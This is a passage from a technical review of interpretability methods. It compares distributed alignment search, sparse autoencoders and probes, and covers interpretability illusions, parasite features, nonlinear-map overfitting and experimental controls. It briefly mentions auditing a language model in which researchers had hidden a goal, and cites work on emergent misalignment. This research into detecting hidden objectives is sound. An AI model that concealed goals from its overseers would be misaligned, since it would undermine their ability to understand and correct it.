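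This calculation depends on the length of the remainder. A swap along a line normally uses a vector of length one. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling the remainder to that length would strengthen their objection, but a swap along the rescaled vector gives 5 again, so the right direction passes the test. The illusory direction passes too, so the toy network can't show whether the test works. The network has a single output, so only one direction in its hidden layer affects that output, and removing the disconnected part of any other direction leaves the same line.

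The objection's general point is sound. A model's representations need not be orthogonal to the directions that later layers ignore, so a genuine representation will usually have some disconnected part. A fall from 141% to 128% is not concerning, but a fall from 47% to 14% needs an explanation.

Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The direction inside the block changed the model's answer on only 4% of pairs, compared with 75% for the direction in the residual stream, and they read 4% as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues prefer log odds because several components usually share a signal, so a single component may matter without changing the answer by itself. But log odds can also mislead. Lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the log odds but changes no answers. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov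 and colleagues trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may do no more than produce the other answer.

The two groups still disagree about what the block contains. It could have two subspaces that both carry the name's position and normally cancel each other out, in which case DAS has separated them and found something real. Makelov and colleagues can't rule this out for any one block, but they find it implausible as a general account, since nearly every feedforward block between a component that writes a variable and one that reads it would need such a pair. The result with random weights makes their position the more convincing. The dispute matters less for comparisons with dictionaries, because MIB searches the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues recommend using DAS.

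### Parasite features

A related problem does occur in the residual stream. *Parasite Features*, the source of the invented rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs, considers two directions that the model may use for unrelated purposes, one that separates inputs by the value of a variable and one that steers the output. A trained map can connect them, so that a difference along the first causes movement along the second. The illusion in the feedforward block is a special case in which the first direction has no effect.

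How easily this happens depends on the maps we allow. For a single dimension, a swap has the form

h′ = h(b) + [r·(h(c) − h(b))]w, with r·w = 1

where r is the direction the swap reads from and w is the direction it writes to. DAS uses rotations, which force r and w to be the same vector of length one. A general linear map can make them different. In the two-dimensional example, r = (1, 0.1) and w = (0, 10) turn the base activation (1, 0) into (1, −20), whereas a rotation can't push the second coordinate below −1.

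*Parasite Features* proves that a suitable linear map exists whenever a steering direction exists and the inputs form two tight, well-separated clusters. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter assumptions. The experiments use a rotation followed by a linear map on two of the rotated coordinates, which is only slightly more flexible than a rotation alone.

In one experiment, rotations could not align the carry in two-digit addition with Llama 3.1 8B, but the more flexible maps could, with the best results at layer 20. To interpret the map, the researchers moved activations around the plane of the two coordinates and recorded the model's answers. Sums with and without a carry separated along one diagonal, and answers that were ten too high or ten too low separated along the other. In a control with ordinary singular and plural subjects, each prompt already lay in the region that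 produced its own verb form.

They then removed the two coordinates. Accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1%. This suggests that the model hardly needs this plane to add, but the test isn't conclusive because other components sometimes compensate for a removal. Someone who used the flexible map as the supervised standard would probably have blamed an SAE for missing a variable that the model may not use.

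Dictionaries have similar weaknesses. *Parasite Features* suggests that an SAE could merge a separating direction and a steering direction into one latent, though it gives no example. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that SAE reconstructions, like DAS swaps, fall outside the natural distribution of activations. This is hard to avoid with swaps because they combine coordinates from different activations. If natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside.

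Moving activations outside their natural distribution is harmless if the change doesn't affect later layers, but it can also activate pathways that normally do nothing. Grant and colleagues added a loss term that penalizes the difference between swapped activations and natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, this reduced the difference without making the interventions less accurate.

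### What happens without the linear restriction

The theorem by Sutter and colleagues shows how far the problem goes when the map can be any reversible function. They prove that some map then aligns any network perfectly with any algorithm for the same task, given five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
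3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

The second assumption implies that an activation identifies its input exactly, so an unrestricted map can compute any variable from it. The third implies that the map can always produce an activation that gives whatever output the algorithm requires. Sutter and colleagues describe this as extreme overfitting. The theorem doesn't show whether anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

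They did learn such maps in their experiments, even for networks that violate the fifth assumption. In the first experiment, a small network received two pairs of items and had to judge whether both pairs matched or both did not. With linear maps, accuracy fell sharply at the third layer, which would normally suggest that the network no longer represented the two comparisons separately. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect at every layer, so it no longer indicated where the network represented the comparisons. The most complex maps still scored over 80% on untrained networks.

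The second experiment used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and the task was to identify who receives an object. Nonlinear maps aligned untrained models of every size almost perfectly with an algorithm that tracks the order of the names. The maps also aligned the two smallest trained models, which can't do the task, though less well.

Linear maps gave a more informative result because they could fail. In the largest model, their accuracy roughly followed the model's own progress during training and came close to perfect only at the end. Sutter and colleagues see this as intuitive support for linear representations but can't justify the intuition formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself on the task, so they may have learned part of the task themselves.

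The restriction to linear subspaces would be a serious limitation if models represented many variables nonlinearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of this for a causal variable in a pretrained large language model, although there is one in small recurrent networks. The nonlinear extensions of DAS that did well on RAVEL might have found the first such cases, or they might have fitted something the model doesn't use. The carry experiment shows that linearity isn't a complete safeguard against this. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even exact agreement between a network and a causal model under interventions doesn't establish where the network represents each variable. That requires a separate assignment of parts of the network to variables.

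### Which controls separate discovery from fitting

Testing on new data catches some of these failures. Sutter and colleagues' nonlinear maps did badly on test sentences with names absent from training. Linear DAS has done better in several cases. The residual-stream direction in GPT-2 worked on new templates, and Wu and colleagues report that an earlier study of the language model Alpaca reached accuracies of about 85%, even on data unlike the training pairs.

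DAS can also fail this test clearly. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes using DAS to search two versions of a model for the carry in four-digit addition. The search used 1,024 pairs for training and another 256 to choose among runs. On 64 new pairs, the swaps worked for one pair (1.6%) in one version and eight pairs (12.5%) in the other. A large training set therefore doesn't guarantee a good score, though the failure doesn't prove that the models lack a carry variable.

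Linear probes can also transfer to new data, as DeepMind's did, but transfer tests only prediction. Joshi and colleagues cite cases where a probe was accurate but steering along its direction didn't reliably change behaviour.

Success on new data can't rule out an illusion, since the direction inside GPT-2's feedforward block also worked on new templates. Researchers therefore compare the learned subspace with others. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) tests each DAS subspace against five random ones with the same number of dimensions, on the same held-out pairs. This test is easy to pass because a random subspace of k dimensions contains only about k/d of an activation's squared length, where d is the full width. For 16 dimensions in Gemma 2 2B, that is 0.7%. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) acknowledges that beating a random subspace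 in its own experiment may show only that the model uses the chosen directions for something.

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses a harder comparison, drawing random directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the activations. It also shuffles the labels and repeats the whole fitting procedure to show how large an effect the procedure can create without a real variable. Untrained networks are another useful baseline, because even linear DAS sometimes beats chance on them, as Sutter and colleagues note.

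An illusory or parasitic direction could still pass most of these controls. It outperforms random directions because it controls the output, and it outperforms shuffled labels because part of it tracks the variable. Three checks on the model's normal computation exposed the problem: swapping the whole activation, randomising the weights of the block, and removing the subspace to see whether the model still did the task. The removal check would be easy to add to any comparison between DAS and a dictionary.

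DAS's lead on the answer position in MIB is probably not an illusion of this kind. The benchmark used rotations in the residual stream and scored them on separate pairs. Neurons, whose directions were not fitted to the variable, also beat the SAEs there.

### Variables nobody has proposed

Even a perfectly reliable supervised search can find only what researchers think to look for. Huang and Hahn point out that methods like DAS need a causal model written by a person, so somebody has to anticipate the mechanism. The researcher also needs data in which the target varies separately from everything else. Joshi and colleagues add that a model may have variables that people have no word for.

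In 2025, Peng and colleagues and the DeepMind team both argued that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. This would explain much of the mixed record of SAEs, since probing, steering and MIB all start from a concept that somebody has already named. DAS and linear probes need labels, so they can't be trained to find a concept that nobody has named.

The evidence that SAEs help with discovery is encouraging but consists mostly of individual cases. SAE latents revealed the question marks in DeepMind's prompts and the length of rejected chatbot replies, but a person could have checked for either with a simple count. The recovery of a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model is more persuasive, because the investigators didn't know the goal and the researchers who hid it could check their answer.

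Other unsupervised methods can make discoveries too. Huang and Hahn compressed 40 artificial features into 12 dimensions. The features formed two groups of 20, with at most one feature active in each group at a time. Their method used only the activations and found two six-dimensional subspaces that matched the groups almost perfectly. They also argue that subspaces are more convenient than SAE latents for describing a mechanism, because a subspace can represent the same variable whatever its value, while different latents are active on different inputs.

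A fair test of discovery would plant several variables in a model, hide them from the investigators, and count how many each method found and how many false leads it produced. False leads matter because a dictionary returns thousands of latents, and people can attach a plausible description to many that have no role in the computation. To check whether a proposed variable is real, a researcher would still build counterfactual pairs for it and run interchange interventions. At that stage the researcher could also use supervised search to test the hypothesis that the dictionary supplied.
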